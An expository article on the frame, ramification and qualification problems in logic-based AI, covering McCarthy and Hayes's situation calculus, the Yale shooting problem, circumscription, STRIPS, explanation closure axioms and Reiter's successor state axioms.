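# The frame and ramification problems: stating what an action changes, what it leaves alone and what follows indirectly

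## What are the frame and ramification problems?

The frame and ramification problems arise in describing actions so that a reasoner can work out their results. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects. Winslett (1988) expressed the frame problem as the question of which facts about the world stay true when someone acts, and the ramification problem as its dual, the question of which facts must change.

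Both problems come from logic-based artificial intelligence, in which a program stores its knowledge as sentences of a formal language and chooses what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. Such a proof needs every step, including those too obvious for people to mention. Philosophers later borrowed the name "frame problem" for a wider puzzle about relevance. Both terms are still used in research on newer systems. *ProRAC* (2025), a paper on reasoning about actions with large language models, relates typical errors of these models to the frame and ramification problems.

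### The telephone example

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* while trying to prove that one person can phone another by looking up the number and dialling it. Their notation, the situation calculus, uses only a few ideas.

They define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so a program has to work with some facts about it. Facts that can vary over time are called fluents. Formally, a fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, which in the simplest case is true or false. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The values at one moment of all the fluents a modeller has chosen make up a state of the model. Later writers used "situation" slightly differently. In Brachman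 and Levesque's *Actions* (2005), a situation is a possible history of the world, made up of an initial situation and the actions performed since, so two situations can agree on every fluent and still differ in how they came about.

The function result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p does action a in situation s. One law that can be written with it is that if p has a key that fits a safe, and p is at the safe in situation s, then the safe is open in result(p, open the safe with the key, s). The opening of the safe is a direct effect of the action, a change that the action's description states outright. Projection means working out what will hold after a sequence of actions, and the telephone plan is a projection of length two.

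McCarthy and Hayes start with seven premises, of which five are facts and two are laws. The facts are that, in the initial situation s₀, the caller has a phone book, the other person has an entry in it, the other person is at home, the caller has a certain object, and that object is a telephone.

- **Looking up.** If the caller has a phone book with an entry for the other person, then after looking up the entry the caller has the right number.
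- **Dialling.** If the other person is at home and the caller has a telephone, then after the caller dials the number the two are in conversation.

The proof begins by applying the law for looking up in s₀, which leads to a new situation, s₁, in which the caller has the number. Applying the law for dialling in s₁ requires that the other person be at home and the caller have a telephone in s₁, but the premises state these facts only for s₀. For the purposes of deduction, s₀ and s₁ are two different objects, and a fact about one implies nothing about the other, so the proof cannot continue. As Schubert (1990) retells it in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, the axioms do not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear.

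The same problem arises in a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, in which someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Given only one rule for the effect of painting and one for the effect of moving, we can conclude that the object ends up in the garden, but not what colour it is, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move.

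McCarthy and Hayes repaired their proof by rewriting the law for looking up. Under the new version, the caller still has everything they had before looking up the number, and the other person is still in the same place. Clauses like these, which state that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, are now called frame axioms. The proof works with them, but McCarthy and Hayes called the additions "quite ad hoc".

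### The price of frame axioms

Ad hoc clauses become a problem because so many are needed. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. Brachman and Levesque give roughly twice that figure, since keeping a true fluent true and keeping a false one false require separate axioms.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning about Action and Change* that ten light bulbs, each on or off, have 1,024 possible configurations, so a before-and-after table for a single switch would need 1,024 rows to record that one bulb changes. Effect laws need far less space. If each bulb has its own switch, two laws per switch are enough (if the bulb is off it goes on, and if it is on it goes off), which makes 20 laws. But each switch also leaves nine bulbs alone, which gives 90 pairs of a switch and an unaffected bulb. With two frame axioms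 for each pair, that makes 180 frame axioms. The number of effect laws grows in proportion to the number of bulbs, while the number of frame axioms grows roughly with its square, so a hundred bulbs need 200 effect laws and 19,800 frame axioms.

This work also has to be repeated whenever the model grows. If a fluent is added for whether the door is open, someone has to go back through every action already in the model and state that it does not open or close the door. Brachman and Levesque illustrate how silly this becomes with the colour of an object, which does not change when people pick things up, use the phone, turn on a light or elect a new Prime Minister of Canada.

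Frame axioms can also be false. Moving an object usually leaves its colour unchanged, but not if the object ends up in a pot of paint. Schubert objects that even the clauses in the telephone example are implausible in a world with more than one agent, since the other person or some of one's possessions may move while one consults a phone book. A long list of frame axioms is therefore tedious to write, and many of its entries hold only if nothing else is happening.

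McCarthy and Hayes already had a possible solution in mind, which explains the problem's name. One would attach a number of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that all the others stay the same. They compared this to assignment in a programming language, where giving one variable a new value leaves the others unchanged.

*The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey by Hayes, gives a reason to expect such a shortcut to work. Most events make small, local changes and start no long causal chains. Opening a door, for example, doesn't repaint the walls or move the house next door. If the world is like that, a list of the changes should carry nearly all the information, and the thousands of frame axioms clumsily restate one regularity. Hayes still held this view in 1987, when he wrote, in a passage that Schubert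 quotes, that there ought to be "some economical and principled way of succinctly saying what changes an action makes".

As a rule of reasoning, this regularity is usually called the law of inertia, which says that by default a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. The law describes how the world mostly behaves, and some actions are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of detonating a bomb, which alters most properties of most things in the room. Still, the law seems sound for switches, telephones and paint, and logicians eventually found compact ways to write it. The best known is Ray Reiter's successor state axioms of 1991, which use one formula for each fluent.

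### The spoon in the cup

Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The rule for this action changes the cup's location. The room's temperature, the date and the teapot's location stay the same, as the law of inertia implies. But the cup has a spoon in it, so the spoon has left the cupboard too, even though the rule for moving cups contains nothing about spoons.

The spoon's movement is an indirect effect, or ramification, meaning a change that the action's description does not state but that follows from how fluents depend on one another. It is indirect only relative to the description, since the same push moves the cup and the spoon at the same moment. Schubert makes this point about a stack of objects. Moving the bottom object directly causes the top one to move, but a reasoner may need any number of inference steps to discover this.

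Other ramifications run through several stages. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, flipping a switch lights a bulb, the bulb lights the room, and one can now sit down there and read. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith have a robot move a bookcase. Everything on the shelves moves with it, and in its new place the bookcase may cover a picture or a heating duct. In their formalised version, the room has two ventilation ducts and becomes stuffy if both are blocked. Moving the bookcase can therefore make the room stuffy, an effect one would be unlikely to list when describing the action. Ginsberg and Smith credit the name "ramification problem" to Finger, whose work dates from 1987.

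If we fix the rule by adding that any spoon in a moving cup moves too, we must also add the sugar lump on the spoon, and the tea. Every other action that can move a cup, such as carrying a tray or pushing the table, needs the same list. Ginsberg and Smith maintain that the number of potential ramifications of an action grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain, which would make a complete list impractical for any model of much size.

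A better idea is to state the dependence once, apart from any action. The necessary formula is that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. McCarthy and Hayes had this formula in 1969, though they did not use it for this purpose. A formula like this, which must hold in every state, is called a state constraint. When the robot carries the cup to the kitchen, the spoon is still in the cup and the cup is now in the kitchen, so the constraint implies that the spoon is in the kitchen, without any rule about spoons.

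That deduction requires applying the law of inertia to one fact but not another. The fact that the spoon is in the cup must persist after the move, while the fact that it is in the cupboard must be dropped. Both were true beforehand, and the rule for moving the cup mentions neither. A reasoner who keeps both will conclude that the spoon is in two rooms, and one who keeps only the wrong one will conclude that it stayed in the cupboard while the cup went to the kitchen. The two problems therefore cannot be solved one after the other, because any concise way of stating what stays the same must allow for changes that nobody wrote down. Hayes's remark about short causal chains may be true of most events, but it does not help identify the fluents at the end of the chain.

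### Three questions under one name

The term "frame problem" now covers much more than the number of axioms. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes how the label for a technical annoyance in one formalism spread to broader research programmes in artificial intelligence and then to supposed objections to computational theories of the mind in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a logical, a computational and an epistemological problem, and the robot with the cup can illustrate all three.

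The logical problem is how to write down an action's non-effects so that the teapot's location after the move follows from a short set of formulas. This is the problem from 1969, and according to the encyclopedia it is more or less solved. The computational problem is how to use the formulas with little computation. A short description of what stays the same helps little if the robot has to go through its whole database, including the teapot and the date, each time it turns a motor.

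The epistemological frame problem is how a reasoner can find what is relevant to an action without considering everything it knows. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor made this problem famous. In the cup example, the problem is how the robot thinks to consider the spoon at all, when it has a million other facts stored and nearly all of them have nothing to do with cups.

According to Lormand, Drew McDermott and Hayes protested that the philosophers' questions have no connection with the original one. They have a point, since someone can work out how to write down non-effects and still have nothing to say about relevance. But the spoon example suggests that the questions are related. A compact set of formulas gives the right answer about the spoon only if a modeller has already thought of spoons, provided a fluent for what is in the cup, and written the constraint that ties the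 contents' location to the cup's. The logical problem starts after that work is done, while the epistemological problem is largely about who or what does it.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to have its usual effect. For instance, the caller's plan fails if someone has torn the page out of the phone book. Varzinczak (2014), in *On Action Theory Change*, illustrates this problem and the other two with the example of buying coffee from a machine. Someone who already holds a coffee and buys another still has the first (frame). Because coffee is hot, the buyer now holds a hot drink, though the rule for buying refers only to coffee (ramification). A robot with a token may still fail to get a coffee because its arm has rusted stuck (qualification).

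A model is closed if anything it doesn't state is taken to be false or absent, and open if anything it doesn't state may simply be unknown. For example, if the robot's database doesn't mention a spoon, then there is no spoon in the cup in a closed model, but there may be one in an open model.

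## Why does a simple default of no change give wrong answers?

Under the law of inertia, a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. The "unless" makes this law hard to write in classical logic. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, because the original proof still works.

A default has to let us withdraw a conclusion when we learn more. If someone moves a red object, we want to conclude that it is still red, but if we then learn that it landed in a pot of paint, we want to withdraw that conclusion. Writing the exception into the rule doesn't help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the set of exceptions is open-ended, and a classical reasoner would also have to prove that none of them applied before concluding anything about the colour.

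A logic is called nonmonotonic if adding a fact can mean that an earlier conclusion no longer follows. Pollock notes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that philosophers had studied this kind of inference for years before artificial intelligence researchers rediscovered it in the early 1980s while trying to solve the frame problem. Three such logics appeared in 1980: Reiter's default logic, McCarthy's circumscription, and a logic by McDermott and Doyle.

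Circumscription is the simplest one to apply to actions. McCarthy introduced a predicate, ab(f, a, s), which means that fluent f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s: something about doing a in s stops f from being true. A single axiom then replaces the long list of frame axioms:

If f holds in s, and ab(f, a, s) is false, then f holds in result(a, s).

We can't use this axiom on its own, because we can't yet prove that anything is normal. Circumscription lets us do so by considering only the models of the axioms with as few abnormalities as possible. A model is one complete way of filling in what is true in each situation without breaking an axiom. It is minimal if no other model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of its own. A sentence follows from the circumscribed theory if it is true in every minimal model.

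For the red object, the minimal models contain no abnormality, so the object stays red. If we add an axiom that moving something into paint is abnormal with respect to its colour, and a premise that the object was moved into paint, we can no longer conclude that it stays red. This is the behaviour we wanted, and McCarthy hoped that it would solve the frame problem.

### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this hope on a very small example, now called the Yale shooting problem after their university. (Later writers usually cite the revised version, *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987).) It involves one person, one gun and four axioms:

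1. The person is alive in the initial situation, S₀.
2. After a load action, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded in s, then shooting in s makes the person dead, and ab(alive, shoot, s) is true.
4. The axiom of inertia above holds for all fluents, actions and situations.

Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots, which leads in turn to situations S₁, S₂ and S₃. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so we expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the person to die. This happens in one minimal model, but not in a second.

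| | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| Abnormality | ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the expected model because no axiom says that shooting uses up the bullet.)

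In the unexpected model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no apparent reason. This breaks no axiom, because axiom 3 applies only to loaded guns and axiom 4 allows the gun to become unloaded as long as the wait counts as abnormal.

Every model contains at least one of the two abnormalities in the table. If the gun is loaded in S₂, the shot is abnormal by axiom 3. If it isn't, it stopped being loaded during the wait, and by axiom 4 that can happen only if the wait was abnormal. Each of our two models contains just one abnormality, and neither {ab(alive, shoot, S₂)} nor {ab(loaded, wait, S₁)} is a subset of the other. Both models are therefore minimal, and all that follows about S₃ is that the person is alive or dead.

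(This counts only the actions in the story. The axioms also cover actions that nobody takes, such as shooting straight after loading, but including those doesn't make either set contain the other.)

Logicians already knew that defaults could conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Nixon was both. The two rules support opposite conclusions, and drawing neither seems right. The shooting example has only one default rule, but its instances conflict with each other. If we assume that the shot is normal, the person survives. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun wasn't loaded when it was fired, so the wait must have been abnormal. Avoiding an abnormality at one moment creates one at another, and set inclusion gives no reason to prefer either.

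Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's logic, and with a different notation for time. They concluded, too strongly, that these logics were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning. In a later exchange with Hayes, Shanahan (1998) distinguished the shooting scenario from what he called the Hanks-McDermott problem. Any solution to the frame problem has to get the scenario right, but the Hanks-McDermott problem arises only for certain approaches.

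### Postponing change

We get the expected model by working forward in time, assuming at each step that everything is normal unless the axioms rule it out. Working backward from the end gives the unexpected model. This suggests breaking the tie by preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called this chronological minimality, and Hanks and McDermott agreed that it gives the right answer for their example.

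Kautz made the idea precise in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986). In his terms, a fluent is "clipped" when it becomes false. History A is at least as good as history B if every clipping in A either also occurs in B or comes after a clipping that occurs in B but not in A.

In one version of the Yale shooting problem, the gun is loaded and the victim alive at time 1, someone fires at time 3, and firing a loaded gun both kills the victim and empties the gun. The expected history has two clippings (facts that stop being true), both at time 4. The strange history has only one, when the gun unloads itself at time 2 or 3. The expected history is better because the strange history has an earlier clipping that the expected one lacks. The strange history isn't better in turn, because the expected history has no clipping before the gun unloads itself.

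Counting changes instead of comparing sets of them also fails. In Hanks and McDermott's version, counting gives a tie, with one change in each history. In Kautz's version, the strange history has fewer changes, so counting would favour the wrong answer.

Kautz then gave a counterexample to his own method. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning, and at time 1000 he learns that it is gone. The method puts off changes as long as possible, which solved the shooting example, but here it implies that the car was there until the last moment before he found out. A thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked, so the sensible conclusion is only that it disappeared at some point in between. Plain minimisation gives this conclusion, because every history in which the car disappears once is minimal, whatever the time.

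A murder mystery shows that the problem isn't only about timing. In Baker and Ginsberg's version, from *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Fred is alive at first, and we don't know whether the gun is loaded. Someone fires it and then waits, and Fred is dead at the end. Anyone would infer that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him. Chronological minimisation instead implies that Fred survived the shot and died during the wait, because that puts the change later. Preferring early changes would put the death at the right moment, but according to Baker and Ginsberg it still wouldn't follow that the gun was loaded.

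At least for these examples, I think Kautz is right that relying on time alone often works because causes come before their effects, but that time is only a stand-in for causation.

Hanks and McDermott also objected to the whole approach. Circumscription was supposed to be a general tool that minimized abnormality in the right way for any problem. If someone must first work out which models are right and then write a special formula to select them, the formula adds little to our understanding.

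### Asking for a cause

A second group of replies put causes into the axioms. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) explicitly described the causal connections between actions and changes, and showed that simple forms of circumscription then handle both the shooting example and a world of blocks that someone can move and paint. The modeller writes laws such as "shooting a loaded gun causes the person to stop being alive", adds that no fluent changes without a cause, and minimises the set of causal laws instead of the set of abnormalities.

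The expected story needs only the two laws the modeller wrote down, one for loading and one for shooting. The strange story also needs a third, that waiting causes a gun to become unloaded. It still needs the law about shooting, even though the gun is empty before the shot, because a causal law concerns a kind of action and holds whether or not anyone performs it. The strange story's set of laws therefore strictly contains the expected story's set, and minimisation rules out the strange story. Minimisation also gives the right answer in the murder mystery, since a loaded gun is the only explanation of Fred's death that needs no new law.

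The method can fail when some effects are indirect. Baker and Ginsberg add a fluent "dead", with a constraint that Fred is dead exactly when he isn't alive. The laws should imply that shooting Fred makes him dead. But in another minimal set of laws, loading the gun kills him, so he is already dead when the shot is fired. In 1989, Baker and Ginsberg considered none of the proposed repairs completely satisfactory.

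Baker presented his method at a conference in 1989 and published a revised version in 1991 as *Nonmonotonic Reasoning in the Framework of Situation Calculus*. It keeps the abnormality predicate but changes how models can differ. In Hanks and McDermott's theory, S₂ is a fixed object, and models differ in what is true in it. If the gun is empty in S₂, no abnormal shot occurs there. Baker lets the result function vary, so models can differ in which situation an action leads to, but every model contains a situation with a living person and a loaded gun.

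The variant by Baker and Ginsberg is easier to follow because it attaches abnormality to states. Two fluents, alive and loaded, give four possible states, and an axiom requires each state to describe some situation, whether or not the story reaches it. Shooting is therefore abnormal in the alive-and-loaded state in every model. Suppose the gun starts out loaded, and someone waits and then shoots. The expected model has only that one abnormality. The model in which the gun unloads itself has it too, but waiting is also abnormal in the alive-and-loaded state. Because this model has all the abnormalities of the expected model and one more, it is no longer minimal.

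The same reasoning solves the murder mystery. If the gun was loaded, Fred's death requires no abnormality beyond the one every model already has. If it was empty, either shooting an empty gun or waiting must have killed him, which adds another abnormality.

The method requires the modeller to supply a list of fluents that describes each state completely, a requirement Baker and Ginsberg admit is "fairly restrictive". It also has to exclude impossible combinations, such as two blocks in the same place, before it minimises anything else.

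Lifschitz's and Baker's methods work for a similar reason. Whether waiting can unload a gun should depend on what waiting does to guns, not on whether someone is about to fire this one. Counting changes is not enough, because a change needs a cause. But requiring causes means the modeller has to specify more. If waiting is the only action in a model of the parking lot, the model has no good explanation for the missing car. The modeller has to include theft among the things that can happen, and allow for a theft that nobody saw.

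### The later history of the frame default

Reiter had proposed a different default in 1980, one without an abnormality predicate. Under his "frame default", a fluent that holds before an action also holds afterwards if it is consistent to assume that it does. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule. When they translated their example into default logic, they kept the abnormality predicate and made "not abnormal" the default.

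Still, the frame default looked unpromising in 1987. Nobody had used it to describe a specific domain, the closely related idea of minimising change had failed, and no known software could reason with defaults. That year, though, researchers discovered that Reiter's defaults closely resemble rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog rule can include a condition "not p", which succeeds if the attempt to prove p fails. The frame default for the gun becomes a Prolog-style rule that the gun is loaded after an action if it was loaded before and there is no proof that it is now unloaded. There is no proof that waiting unloads it, so it stays loaded and the victim dies.

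This depends on writing the effects of actions as rules too. A rule runs only from its conditions to its conclusion, so we can't reason backwards from a living victim to an empty gun. If the law about shooting is an ordinary implication instead, we can make that inference, and Reiter's default then allows the same two outcomes as before.

Programs called answer set solvers later made this kind of reasoning practical. By 2001, the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if several parts of its Reaction Control System malfunctioned. Lifschitz considers the frame default "fully exonerated" by that point, though he helped develop the theory behind these solvers and so isn't a neutral historian. The RCS Advisor is good evidence for his view, because the control system was too complicated for anyone to list every effect of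 every switch. The programmers stated only that flipping a switch changes the switch's position, and the program derived the other effects from rules describing how the system worked.

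## How can a logic state briefly what an action leaves unchanged?

Planning programs had a working answer to the frame problem well before logicians agreed on one. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, describes each action by its preconditions and two short lists. The add list contains the facts the action makes true, and the delete list contains the facts it makes false.

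In the simplified version that is now standard, a state is a list of true facts, and the planner takes any fact not on the list to be false. Suppose a robot moves a cup from the cupboard to the table. The precondition and the delete list both contain the fact that the cup is in the cupboard, and the add list contains the fact that the cup is on the table. If the state has a thousand facts, the planner removes one, adds one and copies the other 999 without examining them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the saying "let sleeping dogs lie".

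This works well for a planner because the planner only has to follow its own imagined actions through a world where nobody else acts. If the first list of facts is complete and the lists for each action are right, every later list of facts is complete too.

However, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that basic STRIPS can't represent actions with uncertain outcomes, fluents that depend on each other, simultaneous actions, or actions that only gather information. The add and delete lists are also instructions for editing a database, so it isn't obvious what a planner assumes about the world when it leaves a fact alone.

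Schubert gives an example where a STRIPS planner assumes too much. A robot wants to stand next to one window but not the window beside it, where a sniper across the street has a clear shot. It starts out far from both. The action of going to the first window has "next to the first window" on its add list, and the planner leaves everything else alone, so it concludes that the robot will not be next to the second window. But the robot might well stop between the two, next to both. Leaving a fact alone means assuming that the action doesn't change it, and here we don't know whether that's true.

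### What could have changed it?

Frame axioms go through the actions one at a time and state what each leaves alone. Andrew Haas in 1987, and then Schubert, went through the fluents instead and asked what could change each of them. For a robot that can walk, paint things, pick them up, put them down and drop them, one of the resulting axioms is:

If the robot is holding x in s but not in result(a, s), then a is either putting x down or dropping x.

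Suppose the robot is holding a box and walks across the room. If it were no longer holding the box afterwards, then by this axiom walking would have to be the same action as putting the box down or dropping it. A second axiom rules this out by stating that actions with different names are different actions. So the robot is still holding the box. The proof uses only classical logic, without defaults or minimisation.

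Schubert calls these formulas explanation closure axioms, because each gives a complete set of possible explanations for one kind of change. The one above replaces the separate frame axioms needed to state that the robot still holds an object after walking, painting or any other action that doesn't make it let go. It is short because few actions change any given fluent, whereas frame axioms have to cover the many fluents that each action leaves alone.

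Schubert admits that he can't make this claim about length fully precise, since it concerns how people naturally describe the world. He argues roughly that the effect axioms already list which actions change which fluents. Declaring that list complete mostly means replacing "if" with "if and only if", which should lengthen the description by no more than a constant factor.

For the robot at the window, he writes an axiom that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going next to something that isn't far from that object. The planner can no longer prove that the robot won't end up next to the second window, unless its axioms imply that the two windows are far apart. It can still prove that painting a wall won't bring the robot next to anything new.

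Schubert also gives a reason for these axioms that is unrelated to the frame problem. People explain familiar changes very quickly. If the grass is wet, for example, it probably rained, the sprinkler was on, dew formed, or some snow melted. A program that understands stories needs this kind of knowledge too. He concedes that such explanations occasionally fail in real life, and restricts his method to predictable worlds without booby-trapped boxes or meteor strikes.

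In such a world, the axioms also justify what STRIPS does. Schubert considers a stationary robot that handles and paints objects, and a plan whose preconditions all provably hold. He shows that looking up the most recent record of whether the robot is holding something gives exactly the answer that follows from the axioms. The sleeping dog strategy is therefore valid reasoning when the closure axioms are true.

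### Reiter's successor state axiom

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined effect axioms and closure axioms into a single formula for each fluent. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, derive one for the fluent "x is broken", starting from three effect axioms:

- Dropping a fragile object breaks it.
- Exploding a bomb breaks any object next to it.
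- Repairing an object makes it unbroken.

We begin by collecting everything that makes the fluent true and everything that makes it false. For any fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) be the condition under which doing a in s makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) the condition under which it makes F false. For "x is broken", γ⁺(a, s) is that a is dropping x and x is fragile, or a is exploding some bomb that is next to x in s. The condition γ⁻(a, s) is just that a is repairing x. All the effect axioms for F now fit into two:

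1. If γ⁺(a, s), then F holds in result(a, s).
2. If γ⁻(a, s), then F does not hold in result(a, s).

So far nothing follows about a phone call, which satisfies neither condition. We therefore assume that the collection is complete, which gives two more axioms:

3. If F does not hold in s but holds in result(a, s), then γ⁺(a, s).
4. If F holds in s but not in result(a, s), then γ⁻(a, s).

These are explanation closure axioms, but now we can produce them mechanically from the effect axioms. To combine all four, we also need to assume that no action satisfies γ⁺ and γ⁻ at once, and that actions with different names are different. The result is the successor state axiom:

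**F holds in result(a, s) if and only if γ⁺(a, s), or F holds in s and γ⁻(a, s) is false.**

We can check this by cases. If γ⁺ is true, F holds afterwards by axiom 1. If γ⁻ is true, F doesn't hold afterwards by axiom 2, and the right-hand side is false as well, because γ⁺ and γ⁻ can't both be true. If both are false, axioms 3 and 4 rule out any change, so F holds afterwards if and only if it held before.

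Filling in the conditions for "broken" gives:

x is broken in result(a, s) if and only if

- a is dropping x, and x is fragile; or
- a is exploding a bomb that is next to x in s; or
- x is broken in s, and a is not repairing x.

A phone call doesn't change whether a vase is broken, because only a drop or an explosion can break the vase and only a repair can mend it. Similarly, waiting can't unload the gun in the Yale shooting problem if the axiom for "loaded" doesn't list waiting among the actions that unload it.

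Axioms 1 and 2 contain what the modeller knew about breaking things. Axioms 3 and 4 add the causal completeness assumption, that the model lists every way each fluent can change. The law of inertia follows from this assumption, so it no longer appears as a separate default. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, a later defence of closure axioms, gives the example that a wall changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. This is reasonable for most walls over a weekend, but not over thirty years, because sunlight can fade them.

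The assumption concerns causes, so it doesn't imply that as little as possible happens. Suppose the robot drops a cup, and we don't know whether the cup is fragile. Schubert points out that with circumscription, we would conclude that the cup survived and therefore wasn't fragile. Reiter's axiom implies only that an intact cup breaks if it is fragile, so it correctly leaves open whether this cup was fragile.

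In some domains, the designers can make the assumption of a complete list true. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter's *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents* describes a meeting scheduler. Under their axiom, an activity is on someone's schedule after an action if and only if the action adds it, or it was already there and the action doesn't remove it. Raising someone's salary neither adds nor removes an activity, so it leaves the schedule unchanged. The designers decide which operations can change a schedule, so they can be confident that their list is complete, whereas nobody can be confident of a complete list for vases.

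### Adding a new way to break things

Suppose we also want the robot to be able to step on things, which breaks them if they are fragile. If we only add a fourth effect axiom for this, we get a contradiction. The existing successor state axiom doesn't list stepping on a vase as a way to break it, so it implies that an intact vase stays intact when the robot steps on it. The new axiom implies that the vase breaks if it is fragile.

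We have to add stepping to γ⁺ in the effect axioms and derive the successor state axiom again. Its first condition becomes "a is dropping x or stepping on x, and x is fragile", and the rest stays the same. We also need a precondition axiom for stepping and a statement that stepping is different from every other action.

The axioms for colour, temperature and the other fluents need no changes, since they already imply that stepping on a vase doesn't affect those fluents. This saves a great deal of work but makes mistakes harder to notice. If the model has a fluent for whether the floor is clean, we have to remember to add stepping on vases to its axiom. If we forget, we can prove that the floor is still clean, which is false, whereas forgetting a frame axiom leaves us unable to prove something true.

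A program can do the rewriting. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) describes a version based on circumscription that generates the closure axioms automatically, so the modeller never has to deal with them. The paper also argues that the division between monotonic and nonmonotonic solutions is less sharp than others had claimed. I think this is right. Reiter's finished axioms belong to classical logic, but when we learned about stepping, we had to withdraw the conclusion that the vase stays intact, and we did this by rewriting the axioms rather than within the logic.

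Reiter's method needs far fewer axioms than writing separate frame axioms. A model with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents has 100,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes five fluents, the action leaves the fluent unchanged in 99,500 of these pairs. At two frame axioms per pair, that makes 199,000 frame axioms. Reiter's method needs one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, or 1,100 in total.

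It also needs the axioms about names, one for each pair of actions. With 100 actions there are 4,950 of these axioms, but they all have the same form, so a program can apply one general rule instead of storing them.

Each axiom stays short even though there are only 1,100 of them. Brachman and Levesque note that the length of a successor state axiom grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions that can change its fluent. The variable a ranges over all actions, so the axiom has to name only the ones that change its fluent. Our example has only 500 such effects, spread over 1,000 axioms. Even an action like detonating a bomb, which might affect all 1,000 fluents, would add only one condition to each axiom, and effect axioms would have to cover those 1,000 effects anyway.

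The precondition axioms also involve a completeness assumption. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it isn't holding anything, the object isn't too heavy, and the robot is next to it. The assumption lies in the "if" part, which takes for granted that nothing else can go wrong, such as the arm having rusted stuck. The method therefore assumes away the qualification problem instead of solving it.

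### Reasoning back to the start

Successor state axioms also let us answer questions about the future by a method called regression. We use the axioms to replace a question about the situation after an action with one about the situation before it. We repeat this until the question concerns only the initial situation.

For example, suppose the robot drops a fragile vase, repairs it and then makes a phone call. We can work backward to find out whether the vase is broken at the end. The phone call neither breaks nor repairs anything, so the vase is broken after the call if and only if it was broken before it. The repair before the call makes the vase unbroken whatever its earlier condition, so the vase is unbroken at the end, and we don't need to consider the drop.

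Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a switch that someone flips twice. The first step replaces "the switch is up at the end" with "the switch is down after the first flip", and the second replaces that with "the switch is up at the start". This leaves an ordinary logical question about the initial situation, which a standard theorem prover can handle.

Regression ignores fluents that have no bearing on the question, but it may have to go through every past action. Finding the colour of a door after 10,000 actions may take 10,000 steps, even if none of the actions involved the door. STRIPS would look the colour up in its list of current facts.

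Michael Thielscher's fluent calculus addresses this by treating states as objects that the logic can refer to. It has one axiom for each action, which defines the new state as the old state minus the facts that the action makes false, plus those it makes true. The axiom resembles a pair of STRIPS lists, but it is a formula from which one can draw conclusions. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, uses a single timeline instead of branching situations. In its basic form, a fluent holds at a given time if some earlier event started it and no event in between ended it. To conclude that nothing ended it, one assumes that the only effects and events are those listed. For example, if no theft is listed, one can conclude that Kautz's parked car is still in the lot.

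### How much is solved?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan judges that the technical frame problem, which is only how to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged, is "more-or-less solved". He adds that several solutions are adequate for logic-based AI research, and that people are still improving and extending them.

His standard for a full solution is higher than what Reiter achieved in 1991, because the solution must also work when actions happen at the same time, have uncertain outcomes, change things continuously or have indirect effects. In his subtitle, Reiter claimed only "a simple solution (sometimes)". His basic method can't handle a coin flip, because the effect axiom says that the coin lands heads or tails, and we can't sort this into conditions that make "heads" true and conditions that make it false. The method also can't handle a bathtub that gradually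 fills with water. It doesn't cover indirect effects either, since its derivation assumes that there are no state constraints to produce them. However, Lespérance and colleagues note that Lin and Reiter later found a way to compile such effects into the successor state axioms.

Shanahan's verdict therefore depends on a family of extensions rather than a single formula, and researchers are still adding to that family. *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* provides a successor state axiom for an agent's knowledge when actions have uncertain outcomes and the agent can know less after acting than before.

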